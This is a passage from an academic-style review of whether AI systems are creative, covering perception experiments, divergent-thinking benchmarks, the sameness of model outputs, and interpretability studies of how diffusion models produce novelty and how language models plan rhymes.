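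The picture test included no question about creativity. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, who presumably sent their best, so the test is better evidence of what a person can get out of an image generator by trying repeatedly than of what the generator does by itself.

### Showing people the process

A label identifies what kind of thing made a work but gives hardly any information about how. To find out which parts of the process people care about, researchers need to reveal each part separately while keeping the work the same. In *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?*, Linkola, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this. With a drawing robot, for example, some people would see only the finished drawing, others would watch the lines appear without seeing what was drawing them, and others would watch the robot at work.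 Researchers could record the robot's movements and replay them so that everyone judged the same process. They could also give the robot a different body and have it make the same drawing.

Linkola and colleagues proposed this partly because a survey of papers from the field's main conference had found no study with general evidence on whether a body makes a system seem more creative. Two studies from 2022 provide some evidence, and neither found a clear effect. Moruzzi (2022), in *The (Artificial) Physicality of Creativity*, expected people to find a robot more creative than software. In her survey the robot scored 0.18 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But respondents only read about the robot. Also, just two of the eight versions of each story had an AI working alone, so any other difference between those two would distort the comparison.

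In *Human-Robot Creative Interactions (HRCI)*, Sandoval, Sosa and colleagues (2022) had a real robot, a small humanoid, tell a story. They varied its movements and whether it kept the original ending or added a twist. Neither significantly affected how creative people thought the robot was, although the movements did affect how alive, likeable and safe it seemed. This could mean that seeming alive is not enough to seem creative. However, the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect much, because the twist was the new part of the story and should have made the robot seem more creative if anything did.

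Information about what a work means may matter more than whether its maker has a body. *Where does the bias begin?* reports an experiment in which people rated artworks 0.23 points less interesting when the label named AI as the maker (4.67 against 4.90). Cues about meaning raised interest by 0.56 points and also reduced the effect of the AI label on how much people liked the works. Whether a description praises or criticizes a work may matter less. *Art in a Frame*, a student thesis based on 199 people, reports that positive and negative descriptions made no difference to ratings of creativity or intentionality, but that people rated human art higher than AI art on both.

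None of these experiments isolates the effect of intention. To do that, researchers could show people the same painting but vary whether they say it was made by a human or an AI, and whether they say the maker set out to convey loneliness or had no particular aim. Both versions would need to describe the maker as equally careful, so that the one without an aim did not sound random. If people infer creativity from intention, the stated aim should raise the ratings for both makers. If it raised only the human's ratings, the likely reason would be that people did not believe the AI had an aim, so researchers would also need to ask participants whether they believed it did.

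### Counting the phrase "creative AI"

Pearson and colleagues looked at what people write instead of asking them. They compared how often the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" appear in Google Books and in News on the Web, a collection of 23.5 billion words from online newspapers and magazines. Use of "creative AI" rises sharply in the books from about 2017 and has also grown in the news.

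Counting uses of the phrase "creative AI" does not prove that people consider AI creative, because the phrase can occur in a denial or a neutral discussion. "There is no such thing as creative AI" counts the same as "I was amazed by this creative AI". The phrase can also name a field or a kind of product. Colton's paper *From Computational Creativity to Creative AI and Back Again* uses it this way, much as "creative writing" can name a course without implying that the writing will be creative.

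Another problem is that the phrase "creative AI" can become more common just because books mention AI more. If they mention it ten times as often, and "creative" comes before it in the same small fraction of cases, the phrase becomes ten times as common without anyone having changed their mind. Pearson and colleagues could have corrected for this by dividing by the number of mentions of AI. Their graphs also stop in 2022, so they show very little about how people have described AI since they began using ChatGPT. A better study would take a random sample of recent sentences about AI and creativity and have readers sort them into those that call AI creative, those that deny it, and those that do neither.

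### Beliefs about consciousness

If people call AI creative only because they imagine a conscious mind behind it, then their usage supports the intentional agency condition. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Dreksler and colleagues as evidence that most people in the United States do not believe in such a mind. The survey would be much stronger evidence if the same people had also said whether AI is creative. If 70 per cent of people denied that AI is conscious and 20 per cent called it creative, all of the 20 per cent could come from the 30 per cent who didn't deny that it is conscious. But if 60 per cent called it creative, at least 30 per cent of people would both call it creative and deny that it is conscious.

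People may also think that AI has aims without thinking that it is conscious. Pearson and colleagues say that several studies found that people tend to attribute intentional agency to generative AI, but that the research as a whole is divided. What people say in a survey may not match how they react while talking to a chatbot.

### From people's judgements to the machine

Studies like these can provide evidence about the ordinary concept of creativity. If that concept required intention, people who think AI has no intentions should call it "not at all creative". In Moruzzi's survey the AI scored about a point below a human, and since the overall average was 0.6, its score was probably near the middle of the scale. A minority may have given the AI the lowest possible score, which the average would hide, and some respondents may have thought it had intentions. Still, the result suggests that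 many people think intention makes something more creative but don't require it. Jordanous and Keller's list, which has no compulsory component, allows for this, as does the account of creativity as an ability.

Paul and Stokes could reply that people use the word "creative" loosely when answering questionnaires. But their own argument relies on how people would react to the sentence "This sunset is creative", so they can't dismiss such evidence altogether. They could reasonably ask for better evidence, such as each person's answers to both whether the AI was creative and whether it intended anything.

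Even perfect evidence about people's concept of creativity would not show whether a machine has intentions. Raj and his colleagues also used prize-winning stories by human writers, and people judged these more harshly too when they believed that AI was involved, although the writers' intentions had not changed. In the picture test, people made the opposite mistake. Whatever their opinion of AI art, between a third and two fifths of respondents chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a human had made it. If they sensed a human intention in it, they were wrong about whose it was, and we cannot tell from their answers whether the generator had an intention of its own.

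One theory avoids this problem by making creativity depend on the audience. Malecki et al. (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, discuss the "Lovelace effect", a term from Natale and Henrickson, who focus on "the level of reception" rather than how the machine functions. On this approach, a program could become more creative because a newspaper praised it, even if the program itself had not changed. This may be a sensible way to study reputations, but whether a language model has chosen "rabbit" before it starts the line does not depend on what its readers think.

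## Measuring the novelty of what generative models produce

To set aside readers' opinions of machines, researchers can measure how unusual a model's output is. Most have used tests that psychologists designed to measure divergent thinking in people, which is the ability to find many different answers to a question with no single right one.

### Three tests of divergent thinking

In the alternate uses task, people have a few minutes to think of as many original uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick. Building a house is an ordinary answer, and using the brick as a paperweight is slightly more original. The Torrance tests include a wider range of exercises, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event or completing an unfinished drawing. Raters typically score how many answers a person gives and how varied, unusual and detailed they are. A chatbot has an advantage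 on some of these measures because it can write long answers without tiring.

The divergent association task (DAT) does not need raters. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, excluding names and technical terms. The scoring software represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which other words appear near it in a huge collection of web text. "Shoes" and "soccer" often appear in similar company, so their vectors point in similar directions. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the version that Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, use, the score for *n* words is

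score = 100 − 100 × [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ sim(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)

where the sum covers every pair of words. This is 100 minus 100 times the average similarity.

Suppose someone's first three words are "cat", "dog" and "thimble", and the similarities (invented for illustration) are 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.12 for cat and thimble, and 0.10 for dog and thimble. The average is 0.34, so the score is 66. Replacing "dog" with "treaty", whose similarity is 0.04 to "cat" and 0.02 to "thimble", lowers the average to 0.06 and raises the score to 94. The standard procedure uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs, while Zhuo and colleagues use all ten, which make 45. People score roughly 77 to 81 on average, depending on the sample.

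The score doesn't measure whether the words are useful. Psychologists accept it because people who do well on it also tend to do well on the alternate uses task and other tests of creativity. That correlation may not hold for language models, which might produce unrelated nouns in a completely different way.

### How models compare with people

In 2023, Erik Guzik and colleagues gave the Torrance tests to GPT-4 and reported that it was more original than nearly all the people in their comparison. That year, Jennifer Haase and Paul Hanel compared 100 people with six chatbots on the alternate uses task and concluded that chatbots had reached human-level creativity. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023), Chen and Ding found that GPT-4 beat 96 per cent of people on the DAT. Other studies favoured humans. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial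 Creativity?* (2026) attributes the contradictions mostly to differences in method.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) later used a far larger human sample, with DAT answers from 100,000 people. GPT-4 again beat the human average, but by less than Chen and Ding's result would suggest. Its best mean score, 85.6 at its highest temperature setting, was above 72 per cent of human scores. Several of the models released up to June 2025 also beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people, let alone that of the top tenth.

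That last comparison is somewhat biased against the models. The researchers selected the top half of people by their scores on this same test, and some of those people probably scored higher than they usually would. But the comparison used all 500 of each model's answers, and the best half of those would also have a higher average than the full set.

HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that in a University of Hong Kong study, about 10,000 people and 200,000 AI responses both averaged around 79 on the DAT. Human scores ranged from about 35 to 95, and AI scores only from 70 to 85. The study's preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, also reports that telling models to answer as if they were Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie lowered their scores.

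Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared them with 26,585 people, whose average score was 80.86. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as models grew. The same pattern appeared when the models wrote film synopses. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, so the exact relationship between size and score is uncertain.

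The broadest comparison is *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), which combined 67 sets of text-based tests, including jokes, stories, metaphors and scientific ideas, and ran them on 83 models. A model that did well in one area usually did well in the others, and a single factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variation between models across six areas. On five tasks that people had also done, the best person was ahead of the best model. Newer models may have closed this gap.

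Two of these results are relevant to intention. Beaty and colleagues found that asking a model to "be creative" improved its scores far more than turning on its reasoning. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that every model scored higher when asked for very different words than when asked for any ten words. Both results are some evidence that models direct their output toward a goal, although the user sets that goal.

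### One original answer and a thousand similar ones

GPT-4's word lists scored well on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), but 70 per cent of them contained "microscope" and 60 per cent contained "elephant". The later GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists. The most common word in people's lists was "car", which appeared in only 1.4 per cent of them. The DAT cannot detect repetition across lists because it compares each word only with the others in the same list.

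The alternate uses task can miss repetition too. Suppose only one person in a hundred suggests grinding a brick into pigment for paint, so the idea counts as original compared with human answers. If a model gives this answer in 900 out of 1,000 conversations, each instance is still rare by human standards and may impress the user, even though 900 users received the same idea. In the Hong Kong study, a random sample of 1,000 words from the human answers contained 577 different words, while a sample of the same size from the AI answers contained 181.

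Having a thousand conversations with one model is more like asking one author the same question a thousand times, wiping her memory after each answer, than like asking a thousand authors. She would probably repeat herself too, and nobody would conclude that she hadn't meant what she said. So repetition by one model is a problem for the variety of ideas in the world but hardly evidence about intention. Matching answers from models made by different companies would be more surprising.

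### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request, whether the answers come from one model or several. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and described the results for 25 models in detail. They measured how similar two answers were by converting each into a vector, much as the DAT does with words. For 79 per cent of the requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

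Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is far too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea. However, the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

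The critics' own data contain better evidence of sameness than the similarity scores. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. However, people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models' answers may simply reflect a popular human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect answers from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

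Other studies do compare models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and a range of language models (102 people and 22 chatbots, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found that AI-generated ideas were less varied than human ones in all five datasets it analysed, although the only models were GPT-3 and GPT-4. Models' answers are therefore probably less varied than people's, but nobody has yet measured the size of the difference well.

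The similarity between different companies' models may also be increasing. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the alternate uses task, the average distance between answers from different companies' models (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The larger drop is hard to interpret because Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single vector. The distance could shrink if newer models format their lists more alike or write lists of more similar length, even if the ideas are as varied as before.

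Users can reduce some of the sameness by rewording the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery and one that told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. All five made the answers more varied by most of the study's measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that a model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers that fitted no clear category roughly doubled. Some of the extra variety may therefore be in how the answers are worded rather than in their ideas.

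### Brainstorming with a person or with AI

People's ideas also become more alike when they work with a model. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found no significant difference between AI and people in creative performance. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by about 0.25 standard deviations, but their ideas were less varied, by almost 0.9 standard deviations.

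Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues thought it fairer to compare working with AI to working with another person. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, describes their experiment at Penn State, in which 68 pairs of people and 72 people working with an AI chatbot did the alternate uses task and wrote stories. The researchers assigned partners at random, and the partners took turns. McAuliffe does not name the model behind the chatbot, and a different one might have done better or worse.

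The pairs that included AI produced about 12 uses for each object, compared with 10 for the human pairs. The chatbot's ideas were also longer, at 13 words compared with three for the human ones. The apparent gain in originality from using AI disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and their variety grew more as the session went on. When the researchers counted only one person's own ideas, people who worked with another person still had more varied ideas than those who worked with the chatbot.

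This experiment tests people collaborating with a chatbot, so it doesn't measure how varied the model's ideas would have been if it had worked alone. If people think of less varied ideas when their partner is a chatbot, some of the difference must come from how they react to it. Lai suggests that participants may have been less engaged. They may also have taken their lead from the chatbot's long answers, or felt no need to impress it.

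### Overlap with the training text

None of these tests checks whether a model has copied its answer. A poem that scores well for originality might be a little-known poem from the training text. To check, researchers list every run of *n* consecutive words in the output and search the training text for each one. With *n* = 3, "the old pond waits for rain" contains four runs: "the old pond", "old pond waits", "pond waits for" and "waits for rain". If only the first appears in the training text, the overlap is 25 per cent.

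The result depends heavily on *n*. Almost any sentence contains familiar pairs of words, while a match of 20 words is unlikely to be a coincidence unless the passage is a proverb or a legal formula. Researchers therefore need to check how much newly written human text overlaps with the same collection. Companies rarely publish their training text, so outsiders have to search similar text instead. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (cited in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, 2026) matches machine text against text from the web.

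Low overlap is good evidence that a model has not recited a passage, provided the search covers the text it might have recited. It is much weaker evidence that the ideas are new. A model could retell *Romeo and Juliet* with the story set on a space station, or translate an obscure Portuguese story into English, without reusing any long run of words. High overlap does not always mean copying, since an original story can contain stock phrases such as "once upon a time" and "happily ever after". Low overlap also does not explain why a model departs from its training text, which depends on the model's inner workings.

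### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Experts are better than word counts at recognising an old idea in new words, so some researchers have asked them to judge ideas for scientific projects. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang did this in two studies of research on language technology. For the first, they built a system around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it looked up published papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts who did not know where the ideas came from rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than ideas by human researchers.

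Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned 19 human and 24 AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the choice of data, but not the central method. A group of 58 experts then reviewed the projects, again without knowing which ideas came from AI. The scores are out of 10:

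| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects, these differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas looked better as proposals than they did once carried out, but it doesn't show that they were worse than the human ideas.

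Part of the drop may come from how the system chose its ideas. If a system generates thousands of candidates and keeps those that look best in a tournament, it will tend to select ideas whose flaws are hard to see in a proposal. A human researcher who submits one idea has much less opportunity to do this.

The fall in novelty is the strangest result, because running an experiment cannot change whether anyone has had the idea before. At least one of the two sets of ratings must be partly measuring something other than novelty. Perhaps an idea sounds unfamiliar in a proposal but turns out to be a small change to a known method once someone has written the code. Or reviewers may rate novelty lower when the results are disappointing. In either case, expert ratings of an untested idea are an unreliable measure of how new it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now, and later systems have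 made discoveries that people have checked.

### Scores that random words can reach

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used the DAT to score a procedure with no creative ability, which drew ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. They ran it 500 times. No family of models beat the random lists at any temperature. The researchers had replaced the usual word vectors with ones that are less likely to overrate rare words, so obscure nouns alone do not explain this result. Most nouns have little to do with each other, so random lists score well.

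Nakajima and colleagues also told the models the test's name and asked them to maximise their score. Most model families scored higher than with the ordinary instructions. Some models therefore seem to have learned what the test rewards, which makes a high score harder to interpret even when the words are not random.

Their solution is to add a cue. A model has to give ten nouns that are very different from each other but all related to a word such as "unity". Random nouns no longer work because they are irrelevant to the cue. On this test, smaller model families often came out as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more relevant but less varied answers. The test is a better measure of creativity because it covers appropriateness as well as novelty. But a program could still draw nouns at random and discard those too far from the cue until it had ten. Ventura's imaginary program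 RASTER produced recognisable pictures in much the same way.

The other measures have the same weakness. A long string of random words will overlap very little with any training text, and a thousand such strings will differ widely from one another. Research proposals and uses for a brick are harder to produce by chance because raters would notice nonsense, but a blind search with a good enough filter could find some that raters like.

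Language models give more varied words when someone asks for variety, so they are not choosing nouns at random. Researchers learned this by changing the request and comparing the answers. A single high score would not have shown it, because "cat", "thimble" and "treaty" in the earlier example score 94 whether someone chose them for their differences or picked them at random from a dictionary.

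## What the inner workings of models show about novelty and planning

Researchers can examine how a model came to write an unusual word to find out whether it chose the word or produced it by chance. This is easier to do with neural networks than with brains, because researchers can record every number a network computes, change a few of them, and run it again from the same starting point.

### How imperfect learning produces new images

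*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a diffusion model that learned to remove noise perfectly would never produce anything new.

To make a noisy picture, the computer shrinks the values of a training picture by a factor *a* and adds noise with variance σ². Given a noisy picture *x*, the best possible guess at the original is a weighted average of all the training pictures, in which picture *y*ᵢ has the weight

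*w*ᵢ = exp(−‖*x* − *ay*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖*x* − *ay*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The term ‖*x* − *ay*ᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the two pictures, so closer pictures get more weight. Suppose there are only two training pictures, at squared distances of 10 and 12. When σ² is 1, their weights are about 73 and 27 per cent. If σ² falls to 0.1 and the distances stay the same, the closer picture has about 22,000 times as much weight as the other. Each step also moves *x* towards the picture with the most weight, which increases that picture's weight further, until *x* is an exact copy of one training picture.

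A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, but real models often produce pictures unlike any they trained on. Kamb and Ganguli trace this imperfect learning to two built-in limits of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. The network adjusts each pixel by looking only at a patch around it (locality), and it treats a patch the same way wherever it appears (equivariance). Each patch therefore becomes more like the training patch it most resembles, and distant parts of the new picture can come to resemble different training pictures. The finished picture combines patches from the training pictures in a new arrangement.

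In the simplest example, the training set contains one completely black picture and one completely white one. A perfect network could produce only those two. A network that works with patches of three by three pixels can produce any black and white pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. Black stripes two pixels wide are possible, for example, but a single black pixel on a white background is not, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

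Kamb and Ganguli turned the theory into a program that predicts a picture from the training collection and the starting noise. They set the patch sizes to match those of trained networks, then compared the predictions with the pictures the networks produced from the same noise. On four collections of small images, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces, the best-fitting versions of the theory had a median *r*² between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also predicted mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Towards the end of the process the patches are only about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

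The theory's predictions were less accurate for a network with self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Their median *r*² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory of perfect copying. This network often seemed to form a recognisable object out of the mosaic. Well-known image generators also use attention and respond to written prompts, so the theory explains only part of what they do.

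In the simple networks, novelty is a by-product of limits on learning. The process corrects itself to some extent, since if somebody smudged a patch halfway through, later steps would clean it up. That may be a modest kind of goal direction, but the goal is plausible patches rather than a new picture. There is also no sign of advance planning. The starting noise determines the final picture, but nothing in the network represents that picture beforehand.

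Novelty that comes from a limitation could still be part of a creative process. A songwriter who misremembers a tune may end up with a better one, and she gets credit if she notices the improvement and keeps it. These networks have no step for evaluating their output in this way.

### Why next-word training discourages planning

A joke such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." is hard to write piece by piece, because the punchline comes last but the writer needs it to choose "shoes" and "spies". *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of planning a "leap of thought" and argues that training models to predict the next word is a poor way to teach it.

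Four toy tasks test this. In one, a set of "parents" each have several "children", and the network has to write two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The parent is like the punchline of a joke, because it connects two otherwise unrelated things. The natural method is to pick a parent first and then two of its children.

Next-word training doesn't encourage this method, because the network always sees the correct earlier words when it learns to predict the next one. By the time it has to predict the parent, it has already seen both children, so it only needs to find what they have in common and never has to pick a parent in advance. As a result, it has to learn separately which children can follow which. With 10 parents of 100 children each, that means learning nearly 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings, while picking the parent first requires learning about 1,000 links between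 parents and children.

The other tasks involve finding triangles in a web of links and writing scrambled lists of links that form a circle or a line when put in order. Nagarajan and colleagues score a network by the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. Suppose a network writes 100 strings, of which 40 are copies of training data, 20 are invalid, and 40 are valid and new. If 15 of the 40 new strings repeat others, the score is 25 per cent.

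One remedy is to train the network to predict several words at once without showing it the correct earlier ones. Training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model this way raised its scores on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks, mainly because it copied less. Much smaller models showed little or no benefit. Small diffusion models, which also work on the whole sequence at once, scored up to five times as high as next-word models of similar size.

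Another remedy adds randomness to the input rather than to the choice of each word. Nagarajan and colleagues put a meaningless random string in front of each training example and a new one in front of each request. The outputs varied even when the model always took the top-scoring word. The researchers suggest that the string may let the model settle on one idea at the start, instead of keeping several open while it chooses each word, but they say they don't understand why it works. If they are right, the model resembles a poet who picks a subject at random but plans the rest of the poem.

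These results show that planning takes more data to learn with next-word training, not that it is impossible. The new strings follow exactly the same rules as the training examples, so their novelty is very limited. In tests on news summaries, training models to predict several words at once made the summaries only slightly more varied, and not in every case.

A model that writes out its working before it answers could put down "sneakers" first and then look for shoes and spies, so it would not need to make the connection internally. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test this, and they doubt that writing out ideas is an efficient way to search a very large number of possibilities. Reinforcement learning may also encourage planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that models have more incentive to plan when training makes them continue from their own words, because a bad start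 then harms the rest of the output.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyming couplet presents the same difficulty as the joke, because the second line has to lead to a word that fits. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise, picking a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To examine the model's internal activity, they trained a simpler network to reproduce that activity using features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sound or the word "rabbit".

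Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the second line, where the model wrote "like a starving rabbit".

The researchers then changed these features to test whether the model used them. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although that does not rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. It also rewrote the rest of the line to fit. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

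Adding a word shows only that the model can write towards a target that somebody else supplies. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of planning because the model had come up with that word itself. Together, the experiments make a good case that Haiku sometimes plans. But most of the detail comes from a few examples. In the poems where the researchers found no planned word, their tool may have missed one, or the model may not have planned. *What's the plan?* points out that outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Claude is a closed model.

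The word that Haiku planned, "rabbit," is an obvious rhyme in a poem about a carrot, so it is not the new part of the couplet. The comparison between a man's hunger and a starving rabbit may be new, but the experiments do not show that the model represented this comparison before it started the line. These results fit Allen's theory quite well, since a maker can settle on an aim and come up with something new while pursuing it. They are weaker evidence for anything like Peacocke's proto-work, which would have to be an early sense of the whole line.

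### Open models that plan and open models that improvise

*What's the plan?* tests for the same kind of planning in models that anyone can download, using a simpler method than Anthropic's. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single point. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The method changed the rhyme in models of every size tested, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, though less reliably in those worst at rhyming.

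In most of these models, the change had to be made at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of planning, because the change may only alter the sound the model has to rhyme with. An improvising model would also end on "light" if it looked back at that sound just before choosing the last word. The researchers therefore removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the middle of the line already led up to it.

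*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports weaker evidence of planning in Qwen-3 models. When researchers steered the models towards a new rhyme, the middle of the second line changed, but not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach. The models seemed to store the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and retrieve it near the end of the second. The largest model examined in this way, with 14 billion parameters, sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

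That model planned more reliably over one or two words, with a coming word affecting its choice of an earlier one. When it completed "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", features for "accountant" were already active. Suppressing these features made "an" less likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented the features from acting through the rest of the network, so the features did not simply favour "an" directly.

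Studies disagree partly because some assume that a model uses any information found inside it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a system that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its later outputs from its internal state, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, which worked well for the largest models in three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the new lines took the other rhyme, though with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could plausibly be between 48 and 78 per cent. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost no lines did. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but relied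 on the last word of the first line instead.

Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is much larger than the Gemma one. The task matters too. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the small model Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign that it had chosen "habit" before reaching the last word. Yet the same model planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which required a "1" near the end of the command. A feature for that "1" was active several words earlier, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket too soon and the program failed.

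The result for Gemma-3-27B makes Anthropic's account of Haiku more credible, because a different team found the same use of the line break in a model that anyone can examine. But the two results don't show that language models in general plan their rhymes, since many seem to be goal-directed without planning much in advance.

### Whether AI can represent its outputs beforehand

Pearson and colleagues write that AI systems appear "unable to mentally represent (even approximately) or desire their target outputs" before producing them. The rhyme experiments test only the claim about representation, not the one about desire. If representing an output means having an internal state that stands for it and helps to bring it about, Haiku's "rabbit" features are a clear counterexample, and "accountant" in Qwen-3 is a smaller one.

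They ruled out even approximate representation, and a person who knows only how a line will end surely has an approximate idea of it. It would therefore be a weak reply to say that the target output is a whole line or poem rather than one word. They could better reply by stressing the word "mentally". If only conscious states are mental, features in a network prove nothing about mental representation. But then their claim about representation is really about consciousness, and nobody could test it by looking for plans. Their claim does seem right about the convolutional image networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied.

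There is also some evidence about larger parts of an output. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave models open-ended prompts and measured how uncertain the topic of the reply was before the first word. They used entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where each *p* is the probability of one possibility. Four equally likely topics give an entropy of 1.39. If one topic has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.17. Models that had gone through the later stages of training had mostly settled on a topic before they began, while models trained only to predict text had not. When the researchers started a reply on a different topic, the trained models became less certain about how to continue.

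Asvin G. and Lindsey call the settled topic a "cached intention", but the result could have a more ordinary explanation. Models often give similar answers to the same request, and a model that nearly always writes about the ocean has little uncertainty about its topic, whether or not anything inside it represents the ocean in advance. Any text predictor's predictions also tend to be less certain after something unexpected. The result is compatible with advance planning, but the experiments that suppress a planned word are much better evidence for it.

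None of this suggests that a model desires its output. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote about a habit instead, and nothing in the experiments indicated that it would have preferred to write about a rabbit. Pearson and colleagues could give up the claim about representation and still hold that AI fails the intentional agency condition because it has no desires.

### Whether a model can tell what it meant to write

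Conscious intention would involve some awareness of one's aims, so it matters whether models can report theirs accurately. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by prefilling replies, which means writing part of a model's answer for it. In one example, Lindsey prefilled Claude Opus 4.1's reply with the word "bread", which was unrelated to the conversation. In its next turn, the model said the word had been an accident.

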